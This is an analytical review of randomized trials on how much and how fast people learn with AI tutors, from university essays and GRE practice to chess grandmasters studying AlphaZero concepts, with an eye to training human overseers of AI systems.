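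These benchmarks should be used with care, because gains are much easier to produce on a narrow test of new material than on a general one. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, a single session of ordinary study without AI raised scores by 1.02 SD, and no school could raise its pupils' general mathematics scores by that much in an afternoon. The 0.28 SD gain from AI is therefore quite a different achievement from the 0.29 SD gain from human tutoring, even though the two figures are almost identical.

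### More learning in the same time

A tutor can increase how much people learn in two ways:

amount learned = learning speed × hours studied

Reports of trials often don't distinguish how fast people learn from how much they learn in total. Learning speed matters more for oversight, because AI companies can't keep lengthening their overseers' workdays. To measure learning speed, researchers have to hold study time fixed or at least record it.

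Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont the same limit of 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing technique CRISPR and write an essay of about 500 words. Students could use AI in a randomly chosen half of the sessions, and about 70% of the students in those sessions did. Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task. They then took the first test, and about a week later they took the second test and wrote another essay, all without help.

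Students without AI answered 30.6% of questions correctly before studying and 56.3% afterward, a gain of 25.7 points. AI access added 7.2 points, so students with access learned about 28% more in the same time. On the later test, the advantage was about 20%. If learning is proportional to study time, 35 minutes with AI access would be equivalent to 42 to 45 minutes without it. These estimates are rough because the tests used different questions and not everyone with access used AI.

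Both estimates have weaknesses. Students with AI access broke the rules more often during the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it lowers the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules during the second test, but its result is less certain statistically (p = 0.068). The essays provide some support. A week later, graders who did not know which students had been given AI access rated the AI group's unaided essays 0.24 SD higher, with similar uncertainty.

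AI may have helped because students with access to it spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching for information. They also enjoyed the task more, which may have contributed. Contractor and Reyes argue that AI makes study more productive when used as a tutor, but gives students less reason to learn the material if it writes the essay for them.

Chat records from the trial fit this account. Of the students who used AI, 61% mainly worked with it, for example by asking for explanations. They scored 0.34 SD higher than the group without AI on the first test and 0.24 SD higher on the second. Another 9% had AI do the work. Graders rated their first essays 1.5 SD higher than the essays of the group without AI, but when these students wrote alone a week later, they did no better than that group. Their test scores were lower than that group's, though not reliably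 so. However, only about six students had AI do the work, and students chose for themselves how to use AI.

Experiments that randomly assign how learners use AI are more convincing. Contractor and Reyes found six in which researchers steered some learners toward using an AI tool as a tutor, by withholding answers, supplying a sequence of prompts or requiring notes. Test scores rose by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations in four of the experiments. In the other two, steering had no clear effect on learning.

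The physics trial by Kestin and colleagues, published in 2025, found a much larger gain in learning speed. Fewer than 200 Harvard students studied two topics, surface tension and fluid flow, learning one in class and the other in their dorms with the AI tutor PS2 Pal. Half used the tutor for the first topic and half for the second. Short tests before and after each lesson measured how much they learned. KQED reports that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time, which implies that their learning speed more than doubled.

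The comparison was also demanding. Kestin's classes use active learning, in which students work on problems together and the lecturer responds, and both groups did the same activities. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) cites an average benefit of 0.47 SD for active learning over lectures in undergraduate science courses.

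The result may still not carry over to other settings. Some of the benefit may come from working alone, because a student alone with a tutor can skip easy material and spend longer on hard material, while a class moves at one pace. Staff scheduled and supervised the dorm sessions over Zoom, which kept students from drifting away. Students took the tests right after the lessons, which is also when Contractor and Reyes found their largest effect. Their trial gave students an ordinary chatbot rather than a carefully prepared tutor, which may explain part of the gap between a 28% gain and a gain of more than 100%.

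### AI tutors compared with human tutors

AI tutors could be useful even if they only match human tutors, who are scarce and expensive. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human tutors in a study of 2,383 people practicing for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. Participants took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took another test. Neither the participants nor the tutors saw the second test in advance.

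Students with AI tutors improved by 6.15 percentage points more than students who watched videos, which is between one and two more correct answers out of 27. On average, they improved by 0.58 points less than students with human tutors. Northcutt and colleagues had decided to treat differences of up to 4.09 points as equivalent, and the result fell well within that margin. Results on the mathematics questions alone also met this standard. Results on the verbal questions did not, and students with human tutors improved somewhat more on them.

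Every session lasted an hour, so this trial fairly compares how much people learn per hour with each kind of tutor. But the comparison group did not study during that hour, so the trial can't show whether people learn faster with an AI tutor than with a good textbook, which is the comparison that matters when deciding whether overseers need tutors.

The AI tutors' clearest advantage was cost. The cheapest model in the trial cost about 7 cents per session, whereas Northcutt and colleagues assumed $75 an hour for a human tutor. Students taught by this model learned about as much as students with human tutors. At this price, a company could give every overseer a private AI tutor for as long as the overseer wanted.

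The Eedi trial also compared AI with human tutors. It involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. The researchers randomly assigned pupils to either written hints or tutoring by chat. Each tutoring session randomly paired the pupil with a human tutor or LearnLM, and a human tutor checked every message LearnLM drafted before the pupil saw it.

Pupils who answered a question wrong got help and then tried it again. On this second try, 93.0% got it right with LearnLM, 91.2% with human tutors and 65.4% with written hints. The first question on the next topic, which pupils answered without help, was a better test of learning. The success rates were 66.2% after LearnLM, 60.7% after human tutors and 56.2% after written hints.

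The 5.5-point advantage over human tutors is promising but uncertain. The LearnLM team give a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4 points, which includes zero, and put the probability that LearnLM was really better at 93.6%. The advantage over written hints is much more certain. None of these results measures learning per hour, so we can't tell from them whether LearnLM's pupils learned faster or just had longer conversations.

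This trial did not test whether AI can teach reliably without supervision, although Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* concludes from it that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own". The supervisors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's messages with at most a tiny change, and found only five factual errors among 3,617 drafts. But they edited or rewrote many of the rest, most often to adjust the pace when more questions would have frustrated the pupil. Without supervision, LearnLM might have kept questioning pupils who had already understood, and some would probably have given up.

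AI can also help human tutors. Stanford SCALE describes a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies that a tutor can use or edit. Among 1,000 elementary school students, those whose tutors had it were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. The benefit reached 9 points for students with lower-rated and less experienced tutors. This arrangement might suit unfamiliar concepts, since human teachers will at first be inexperienced at teaching them.

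### Longer study

In the trial by Chung and colleagues, high school students in Taipei took a five-month Python course, all with an AI tutor. The researchers randomly assigned them either to the program described above, which chose each student's problems, or to a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with personalized problems scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam without devices, enough to move an average student to about the 56th percentile.

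They also practiced for much longer, about an hour per module against half an hour or less for the others, according to The Hechinger Report. Over ten modules, this adds up to at least five extra hours. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, so the students who practiced longer spent more time on each one. When Chung and colleagues separated the effect statistically, time on the platform accounted for essentially all of the gain. They caution that students were not randomly assigned to study longer, so this analysis can't prove that the extra time caused the gain.

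The trial provides no evidence that personalized problems raise learning speed, and the gain per hour of practice may even have fallen. Keeping students practicing is still an achievement, since many earlier tutoring systems failed to do so. Most of the benefit went to beginners (0.215 SD), while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing (0.008 SD). It is hard to say which group overseers would resemble, because they would be experts in their field but beginners at a concept that nobody had taught before.

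Chung and colleagues also describe 0.15 SD as equivalent to six to nine months of schooling, because students in strong school systems gain about 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year. By that conversion, the 0.28 SD that Contractor and Reyes found after 35 minutes would equal about a year of school, which is absurd. The conversion doesn't account for how much easier it is to raise scores on a test of one narrow subject. Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

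Other trials planned for equal study time but did not fully measure it. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, tested Medly, a tutor for the GCSE exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Pupils were to revise the same science topic for 30 minutes a week for four weeks, a random half with Medly and the rest however they liked. Pupils with Medly then averaged 13.95 marks out of 35, compared with 11.39 for the others. The effect was 0.33 SD, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.48.

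The two groups may have studied for different amounts of time, since the researchers logged how many questions pupils answered on Medly but had no comparable record of the other group's revision. Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 30.7% did not take the second, with more dropouts in the comparison group. If weaker pupils were more likely to drop out of one group than the other, this could have biased the result in either direction. Pupils also practiced written answers on Medly, which marked them against the exam boards' criteria, so some of the gain may reflect better exam technique. The pupils had already studied the topics in class, so the trial tested how well a tutor helps people consolidate a concept, which is easier than teaching it for the first time.

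Li and colleagues ran the largest of these trials, with 7,200 students in 55 university classes. Instructors designed their own AI tools, including tutors, practice problems and simulated clients for students to question. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools at once or a term later, and compared how exam results changed from earlier years. The tools raised scores by 0.32 SD with students weighted equally and by 0.26 SD with classes weighted equally. The first figure has a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true effect could be small or very large.

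Engagement did not detectably change, but this is weak evidence that students learned more without studying longer. The measures differed between classes, and recorded attendance or participation misses most of what students do at home, a problem Li and colleagues acknowledge. Their trial is good evidence that AI can improve exam results across many courses, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from faster learning.

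Averages across trials also mix faster learning with longer or shorter study, because many studies in this field let students decide how long to work. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments in which students used AI and later took an unaided test, and found a mean effect of 0.19 SD, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Results also vary widely, and in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD.

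### Experts and advanced material

Overseers of AI systems will mostly be trained adults, but very few trials have included such people. The 14 experiments in the pool all used students, because Contractor and Reyes excluded working professionals. The closest to an exception is a trial with 77 medical interns in China, who spent two weeks learning pediatric cardiology with or without ChatGPT. The two groups' scores on an exam taken without AI hardly differed (−0.07 SD), but both groups scored near the maximum, so the exam could not have shown much benefit.

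Contractor and Reyes also summarize several studies of people at work. In one, by Autor and colleagues, patent lawyers used an AI drafting assistant and later worked without it. Only the senior lawyers had improved, perhaps because they knew enough to recognize what was good in the drafts. In another, by Shen and Tamkin, software developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library later scored substantially worse on an unaided test than developers who had learned it without AI. Among the AI users, those who asked the assistant to explain its code did better than those who had it do the work for them.

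The developers are probably the closest match to overseers, because they were skilled adults learning something new in their own field. But instead of a tutor, they used an assistant that would also write the code. Nobody seems to have run a trial in which experts study difficult new material for a fixed number of hours, some with a purpose-built AI tutor and others with the best written materials.

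A trial by the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and others, featured in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, was more encouraging. Law students who used AI early in a legal task did better later even without it. The tasks were more structured than much real legal work, according to Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026). Li and colleagues' trial included graduate classes but was too small to compare settings. Kestin told Jill Barshay of The Hechinger Report that early signs from using PS2 Pal for homework were promising for basic problems but not for advanced ones.

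### Subjects that teachers already understood

In all of these trials, the tutors taught material that humans already understood. Kestin's team had the solutions to every problem. Eedi had written explanations of common misconceptions. A language model wrote the problems for Chung's program from existing lecture slides and practice problems, and teaching assistants checked each new problem. Li and colleagues attribute their results largely to instructors' knowledge of their own subjects and students. Even the students who used ordinary ChatGPT had an introductory reading and studied topics that are widely covered online.

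StudentBench gave its tutors the least help, leaving the models to plan their own lessons and write their own practice problems and answers. But the GRE is a familiar exam, and a student who suspected a mistake could check the mathematics. Students disputed the least trusted model's answers to about 11% of the mathematics problems they attempted with it. Some of those answers were probably right, and a student who knows some algebra has a fair chance of telling which.

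A machine concept would be harder to learn. In one chess concept, AlphaZero provokes a pawn move and later sacrifices its queen. AlphaZero's moves could serve as an answer key, as they did for the weaker copy of the program that learned from them. But teachers have spent generations finding out how pupils misunderstand fractions, and nobody has a comparable list for this concept. A language model tutor would have little more information about the concept than the learner, since its training text would not contain it. If the tutor explained a familiar idea instead, the learner might improve quickly on the tutor's exercises while learning the wrong thing.

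## When learners ignore the tutor or let it do the work

In most of the trials described so far, researchers made sure that learners talked with the tutor. On Eedi, for example, a chat opened when a pupil chose a wrong answer. Left to themselves, many learners ignore an AI tutor, and others get it to do the exercises for them. Learners who ignore the tutor score about as well as they would have without it. Those who let it do the work do better during practice, but often do worse than other learners once they have to work alone.

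### One click away

The best evidence on learners ignoring AI tutors comes from a trial of Khanmigo, the tutor on the learning website Khan Academy. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested it for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Students there who were behind in mathematics already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, for a total of 28 grade-level groups with the tutor and 25 without. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which already included some practice software in 14 of the 18 schools.

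Students in the chosen grades gained an extra 0.06 SD per school year on average over two years, though this result is only borderline significant. In the second year, they practiced more and gained an extra 0.08 SD. Both figures include students who had improved enough to leave the remedial program. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a student who took part for the whole second year gained 0.14 SD. Attendance was the same in both groups, so the extra learning did not come from extra lesson time.

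The gain may not have come from the tutor either. Students gained about 0.007 SD per hour of practice. An earlier study of Khan Academy without AI, by Eames and colleagues, found about 0.005 SD per hour in the average classroom and 0.009 in classrooms where practice led to mastery most efficiently. In the Tennessee trial, students who mastered more skills learned more. Once Oreopoulos and Low accounted for skills mastered, students who chatted more with Khanmigo did not learn more.

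The message records from the second year suggest why. Almost all students (96%) sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the median student sent none on two-thirds of the days they practiced. A tutor should be most useful when a student makes a mistake, yet the median student wrote in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made one. Of all messages, 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Another 13% were low-effort replies such as "idk" or demands for the answer, and 9% were off-task, including requests for raps and jokes. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

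The bare answers are hard to interpret, because people tend to give short replies to a tutor that keeps asking questions. Students also used Khanmigo so little that we learn almost nothing from this trial about how well it teaches someone who does talk to it. Oreopoulos and Low can't rule out that it helped when students used it.

In January 2026, Khan Academy tried to make Khanmigo easier to reach by having the chat window open by itself shortly after the page loaded, but students wrote no more often than before. The organization's leaders later acknowledged that the tutor had been "a non-event" for most students, who often struggled to formulate questions for it. They have since redesigned the site so that Khanmigo starts automatically during practice, but the change came too late to be tested in the trial.

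Overseers would be paid adults and would probably use a tutor more than 12-year-olds in a remedial class do. But they could find it harder to ask the right question, because someone who lacks a concept may not realize there is anything to ask about. If they misapply the concept to a case, they may not find out unless the software marks their answer.

### Getting learners to use the tutor

One remedy is to have a person encourage learners. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, tried this in two randomized trials with 355 elementary school students, who were supposed to use an AI reading tutor for two half-hour sessions a week. Some students worked alone, while the others worked in small groups with a human helper who motivated them and sorted out technical problems but did not teach reading. The helpers were after-school staff in one district and middle school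 students in the other.

Among students without a helper, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never used the AI tutor. Average use was about 2 minutes a week in the first district and 5 in the second. Helpers raised it by about 1 minute in the first and 4 in the second, even though check-ins and reflection took up roughly half of each session. Students with a helper also read 71% to 80% more stories, but their reading scores did not improve. This is unsurprising, because the helpers added only about 22 minutes of use over the whole program in the first district and 98 in the second, and the tutor's provider says that benefits typically begin at 30 minutes a week.

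A program can also give help without students having to ask for it. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nearly 7,000 students in the same Tennessee district. Each student spent one class period on a practice program called NUMI and took a four-question test about a week later. The researchers randomly varied whether NUMI included an AI tutor and whether students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. The tutor started a step-by-step walkthrough after a student's first mistake, while students without the tutor just saw a worked solution.

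Among students without the tutor, the three-in-a-row rule raised the share who got three in a row on the first exercise from 30% to 58%, and students spent almost seven more minutes on that exercise. But they did no better on the test a week later. Some had presumably got their three correct answers through luck or by repeating very similar problems.

The tutor looked more useful when students also had to follow the rule. After a mistake, students with the tutor got the next question right 40% of the time, compared with 32% for students without it. Students with the tutor also needed about one fewer attempt to reach their next correct answer, but took 8.2 minutes instead of 5.3. These comparisons are somewhat unreliable because the tutor also affected which students made mistakes.

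On the delayed test, 40.2% of the students with the tutor correctly answered the question on the first exercise, compared with 37.0% of those without it (p = 0.065). The difference of about three points is small, but practice alone added only about four points on this exercise. Students who had the tutor without the rule got no clear benefit. Because everyone had the same class period, the comparison is a fair test of learning speed, and it shows a small gain at best. Oreopoulos told FutureEd's *From the Field* that the study offered "at least some hints" that the AI had positive value.

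### When the tutor does the exercise

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial of learners letting the tutor do the work, with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. One group practiced mathematics with their usual materials, and another used a chatbot much like ChatGPT. A third group used a version that, according to Knowledge at Wharton, drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

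According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, students with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on a test they took alone. Students with the version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems, but scored about the same on the test as students without AI. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that students may have lost interest once they realized the tutor would not give them the answers.

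In this trial, students without AI had the lowest practice scores but did at least as well as anyone on the test, so practice scores were a misleading guide to learning. A company that judged its overseers' training by how well they did with the tutor switched on could be misled in the same way.

Other trials have found smaller harms or none. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), researchers randomly gave some students in a course on mathematical proofs earlier access to AI tools. Those students got higher homework scores but did not do detectably better on the next exam. Later, when everyone had access, students who sent the chatbot more messages did worse on the following exam. The heavier use may not have caused the lower scores, because less confident students used the tools more and might have done worse anyway.

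The harm to software developers mentioned in the previous section was large. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The developers who had the assistant scored 4.15 points lower (0.74 SD) and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check AI-written code.

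Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI scored higher because they had to fix their own errors. In screen recordings of the group with AI, four developers had the assistant write all their code. They finished in about 20 minutes and averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four repeatedly asked it to check or repair their code. They saved no time, taking 31 minutes, and averaged 24%. The seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and averaged 65%, close to the average for developers without AI.

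These subgroups are tiny, and the developers chose for themselves how to use the assistant. The researchers also paid the developers a flat fee and told them to finish as quickly as possible, which gave the developers a reason to delegate. Someone whose job was to learn the library might have behaved differently.

### What a help button costs

A longer trial involved chess students who did want to learn. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani recruited over 200 of them for a 12-week training program. According to the project page *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, all of them received automatic tips that alerted them to important moments, and a random group could also press a button whenever they liked for help that could reveal the solution.

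In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis reports that students who could press a button for AI help improved by 30%, while students without the button improved by 64%. The students with the button played better during training games but worse when tested without AI. They also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that pressing the button made training feel less rewarding.

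Playing less explains only part of the difference. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer games would have reduced the gain from 64% to about 49%. The actual gain was 30%, which suggests that students with the button also learned less from each game. This estimate is rough because games differ in length and later games may teach less than earlier ones.

The students knew they were relying on the button too much, but their requests still rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models this sort of temptation among junior researchers. If resisting an easy option takes effort, having AI available can leave researchers in the model worse off even if they never use it. The model also allows for cases in which AI leads people to learn more.

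Both groups in the chess trial had AI tips, so we can't tell whether the automatic tips were better than no tips. But the trial shows that adding a button for requesting tips can make a tutor with good automatic help much worse.

### Are experts safer?

Contractor and Reyes summarize a study by Autor and colleagues in which only the senior patent lawyers improved. At first sight this is encouraging, because overseers would also be experts. If senior people in general still learn while using an ordinary assistant, overseers perhaps could too.

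In the other studies, however, experienced learners had trouble too. Over half of Shen and Tamkin's developers had at least seven years of coding experience, and the group without AI had higher average quiz scores at every level of experience. In the chess trial, advanced players relied on the button too much, as beginners did. Motivation helped more than skill. Students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study were hurt less by having the button, but it still hurt them.

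The results may differ because the senior lawyers could recognize good drafting. The developers were experienced programmers but new to the ideas behind Trio, so they had less basis for judging the code they received. An overseer learning an unfamiliar concept would be in the developers' position, however senior they were in their own field. But this explanation is only a guess, and it would be risky to build a training program on the patent lawyers' results alone.

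### Designing the help

People will use a tutor that gives answers freely but may learn little from it, and they may stop using one that withholds answers. A sensible compromise for training overseers might be to have the learner try a case alone first. If the answer is wrong, the tutor gives a hint, offers a fuller explanation only if the hint fails, and then sets a new case for the learner to solve without help. Nobody seems to have tested this whole sequence on adults, and the evidence for its parts varies a good deal.

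The case for attempting a problem first comes mostly from the chess trial. Poulidis reports that the losses came from help with problems that were hard but within the student's ability. Help with problems that were trivial or far too hard made little difference. Students decided when to press the button, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between the two groups.

If this holds up, overseers who have some grasp of a concept should attempt cases before getting help, but making them struggle at the beginning would waste their time. Shen and Tamkin provide a small reason to doubt that the order matters so much. Two of their developers had the assistant write the code first and then questioned it until they understood, and both did well on the quiz. Two people are too few to settle the question, but it would be easy to test properly.

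Attempting a task first also takes time. Four of the 26 developers without AI did not finish the second task within 35 minutes, while everyone with AI did. Unfinished tasks matter less when the goal is learning than they would at work, but an overseer who gets stuck on one case will see fewer others.

The evidence for giving hints before answers is stronger, at least as a way to avoid harm. It includes the Turkish trial and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which summarizes trials with 1,222 participants. In those trials, AI help reduced later unaided performance by about 0.42 SD, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Participants chose what to ask for, so those who asked for solutions may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their scores.

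It is much less clear that hints make people learn more than they would without AI. Hints also take longer than answers, and the Khanmigo trial shows that students can easily decline them. NUMI has a feature that may be worth copying. When students asked for help getting started, the tutor gave them a choice between the right first step and one based on a plausible misconception, so they had to think before going further. The researchers did not test this feature separately. To use it for a newly discovered concept, somebody would also have to work out the plausible misconceptions.

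Of these design choices, triggering help after an error most directly addresses the problem of students ignoring the tutor. Under the three-in-a-row rule, students with NUMI's tutor went through an average of 2.3 walkthroughs in a single class period, and 42% of them typed at least one substantive message about the mathematics. It is also the only one of these choices tested in a large trial that compared the same software with and without AI, but the tutor in that trial also offered help before students made mistakes. That tutor's advantage on the delayed test could easily be due to chance.

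Students took about three minutes longer to get back to a correct answer after a mistake, and they reached less of the later material. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest saving the long walkthroughs for students who are stuck. That would also suit overseers, who may often make careless errors that need only a brief correction.

The remaining choice is how much learners should practice without the tutor. The developers and chess students who had less help did better later, which favors a good deal of unaided practice, but the effect of NUMI's rule shows that getting many answers right is not enough. Asking learners to explain their reasoning may be a better use of the time. In an experiment by Chen (2026), students who explained calculus in their own words and got feedback from a language model were better at applying it to new problems, even though they did 3.5 times fewer practice problems.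 This may not have saved time, because writing explanations is slow.

Unaided practice is also hard to arrange. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the developers assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot with stricter instructions, about 25% still did. The researchers had to recruit through a different platform and record people's screens before they could verify that this group was working without AI. A company that wants its overseers to practice unaided may have to supervise them similarly, since they can easily open another chatbot in their browser.

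## Teaching people concepts taken from a model

The tutors in these trials taught subjects that people already understood. In a few other experiments, people have used example chess positions, written explanations or altered images to try to learn something a machine had worked out. The best-known of these had only four learners, but they were among the world's strongest chess players.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

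Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, filtered them for teachability and novelty, and tried to teach some of them to Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Players this strong know most of what chess books teach, so an idea that is new to them is probably new to people in general. They are also used to learning from puzzles grouped by theme, so the researchers could teach by example without having to put the concepts into words.

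Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. In the first phase, they chose a move in four puzzles per concept. In the second, they studied the same puzzles alongside the line of play that AlphaZero preferred. In the third, they solved four new puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
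|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but the fourth by only one puzzle. If all 104 answers were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2–4% of the time. But the answers came from only four people, who each answered several puzzles on the same concept, so they were not independent and the result is less certain than that.

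The human trial's lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Schut and colleagues used a comparison student only when they taught concepts to a weaker copy of AlphaZero. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might expect the answer to be a quiet, odd-looking move and search for one. The final puzzles may also have been easier, since the researchers acknowledge that difficulty varied. A control group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions and then tried the same final puzzles.

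But the scores may understate what the players learned. In the final phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, which counted as wrong. Schut and colleagues call this overthinking and suggest that the players fell back on strategies they knew better. A player who notices the right idea but rejects it has still learned something, though not yet when to trust the idea.

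### A concept that was learned and one that was not

One of the concepts combines improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. The grandmaster who studied it matched AlphaZero in none of the four puzzles at first and in two afterward. The early puzzles included the position in which AlphaZero's bishop provokes a pawn move and then retreats. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square, a natural developing move. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the provocation "clever".

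In another early puzzle, AlphaZero made a modest queen move to prepare for pushing a pawn from in front of its own king. The grandmaster had wanted to advance a pawn on the other side of the board, and called AlphaZero's pawn push "not natural".

In the final phase, the same grandmaster found two of AlphaZero's moves, both with a bishop. The first ties Black's rook to the defense of a pawn before White starts to play on the other side of the board. The second improves Black's position and makes White's planned pawn advance fail. The grandmaster can't have found these by memorizing earlier answers, because they are different moves in different positions. But every grandmaster knows how to stop an opponent's plan, so this one might have found both moves without the lesson.

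The concept that a grandmaster failed to learn involves accepting less material in return for more space. In the first phase, the grandmaster chose the right pawn move but missed part of AlphaZero's plan to bring its queen up behind the pawns and advance them slowly. In the final phase, AlphaZero pushed a pawn on the edge of the board instead of trying to win back material. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could then keep the extra material by moving a rook. In AlphaZero's calculations, the rook is badly placed after that move, and White keeps pushing the pawn to weaken Black's pawns.

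Schut and colleagues suggest that people and AlphaZero weigh the same considerations differently. Players learn early to control the center, develop their pieces and bring the king to safety, but in this position AlphaZero left its king in the center. The researchers compared the concept with labeled ones and found links to active rooks and an unsafe king.

The concept was probably harder to learn because it clashed with ordinary principles, but that can't be the only reason. The concept that a grandmaster apparently did learn also broke those principles, since it involved pushing a pawn from in front of the king. Schut and colleagues also suggest that the first concept was simply difficult and needed more examples. Different players mostly studied different concepts, so we can't tell from the trial which concepts are easier to teach.

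Some of AlphaZero's choices may also suit it better than they suit people. AlphaZero trained against itself, so it learned to play against a very strong opponent, and its training didn't reward finishing games quickly. People get tired, and often simplify a winning position to avoid mistakes. A grandmaster who turns down a complicated line may be making the right choice for a human player, even if AlphaZero's move is stronger. This difference matters less for oversight, because an overseer only has to understand and judge a plan, which is easier than carrying it out.

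### Michie's standard for machines that teach

In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a standard that requires the comparison missing from the grandmaster trial. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) explains the standard and how to measure it. Machine learning is "weak" if the system only gets better at its task as it sees more data. It is "strong" if the system also expresses what it has learned in symbols people can read. It is "ultra-strong" if the system's explanations make people measurably better at new cases than studying on their own would.

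Researchers test this by randomly dividing people into two groups. One group briefly studies examples, while the other studies what the machine produces from them. Both then face new cases without looking back at the material:

effect of the explanation = (average score after machine explanation) − (average score after self-study)

If people average 60% after studying alone and 75% with the explanation, the effect is 15 points. If both groups average 75%, the effect is zero, although both may have learned a great deal. The measure therefore shows how much the explanation helps, not whether people can learn the concept at all. An overseer who learned a machine concept from examples alone would be just as useful, but that learning wouldn't count toward the effect.

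According to Ai and colleagues, explanations also did harm in earlier experiments when absorbing them took more effort than solving the problem unaided. But some of these experiments did meet Michie's standard. In one, people learned a winning strategy for a simple game, and in another, they rediscovered merge sort, a method for putting a list in order. In both, researchers used templates they had written by hand to turn the machine's programs into explanations. This requires an expert for every new subject, so Ai and colleagues tried to automate the writing.

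### Explanations written by language models

In the trial by Ai and colleagues, people had to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit using as few tests as possible. The best first test divides the possible faults into two equal groups, because either result then rules out half of them. The value of a test depends on p, the share of the possible faults that fall in the smaller group:

value = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

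With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four has a value of 1, and one that splits them one and seven has a value of about 0.54. In circuits where no test splits the faults evenly, the researchers rescaled the values so that the best available test scored 1.

A program that learns logical rules first learned this strategy in five steps, using a single circuit for each. Two language models trained on code then put the rules into plain English, and another model combined their versions into one explanation. Three models graded the candidate explanations, and the researchers checked the top quarter themselves. For one of the three lessons, they had to reject other highly rated explanations because these ignored the circuit's structure.

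All 144 people in the analysis got feedback during practice. Of these, 62 also read the machine-written explanations, 42 also read short ones written by experts, and 40 got only the feedback. Everyone then chose tests in five circuit puzzles, five puzzles about finding a clog in a system of water pipes, and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The pipe and list puzzles tested whether people could transfer the strategy. The three groups did not differ reliably on the circuits (p = 0.32), the pipes (p = 0.85) or the lists (p = 0.41).

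Ai and colleagues then looked for subgroups that had benefited. Among the 56 people who did best on their first trial, those with expert explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on the circuits than those who had studied alone. Machine-written explanations still made no difference. People who start well may be able to use a short rule better, but this comparison was exploratory and involved only about 19 people per condition.

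The evidence from the other two subjects is weaker still. A benefit appeared only after the researchers also divided people by reading time, and it appeared among slower readers for the lists but among quicker readers for the harder pipe puzzles. This looks more like chance than a fact about how people learn.

The failure of the grades is more informative. The language models graded the machine-written explanations higher than the experts' hand-crafted ones, which had taught people successfully in earlier experiments. The models were instructed to consider depth, creativity and level of detail, which tends to reward longer answers, while the experts' explanations were brief and kept to the decision rule. A company that relied on such grades to choose training material for its overseers could easily end up with worse material.

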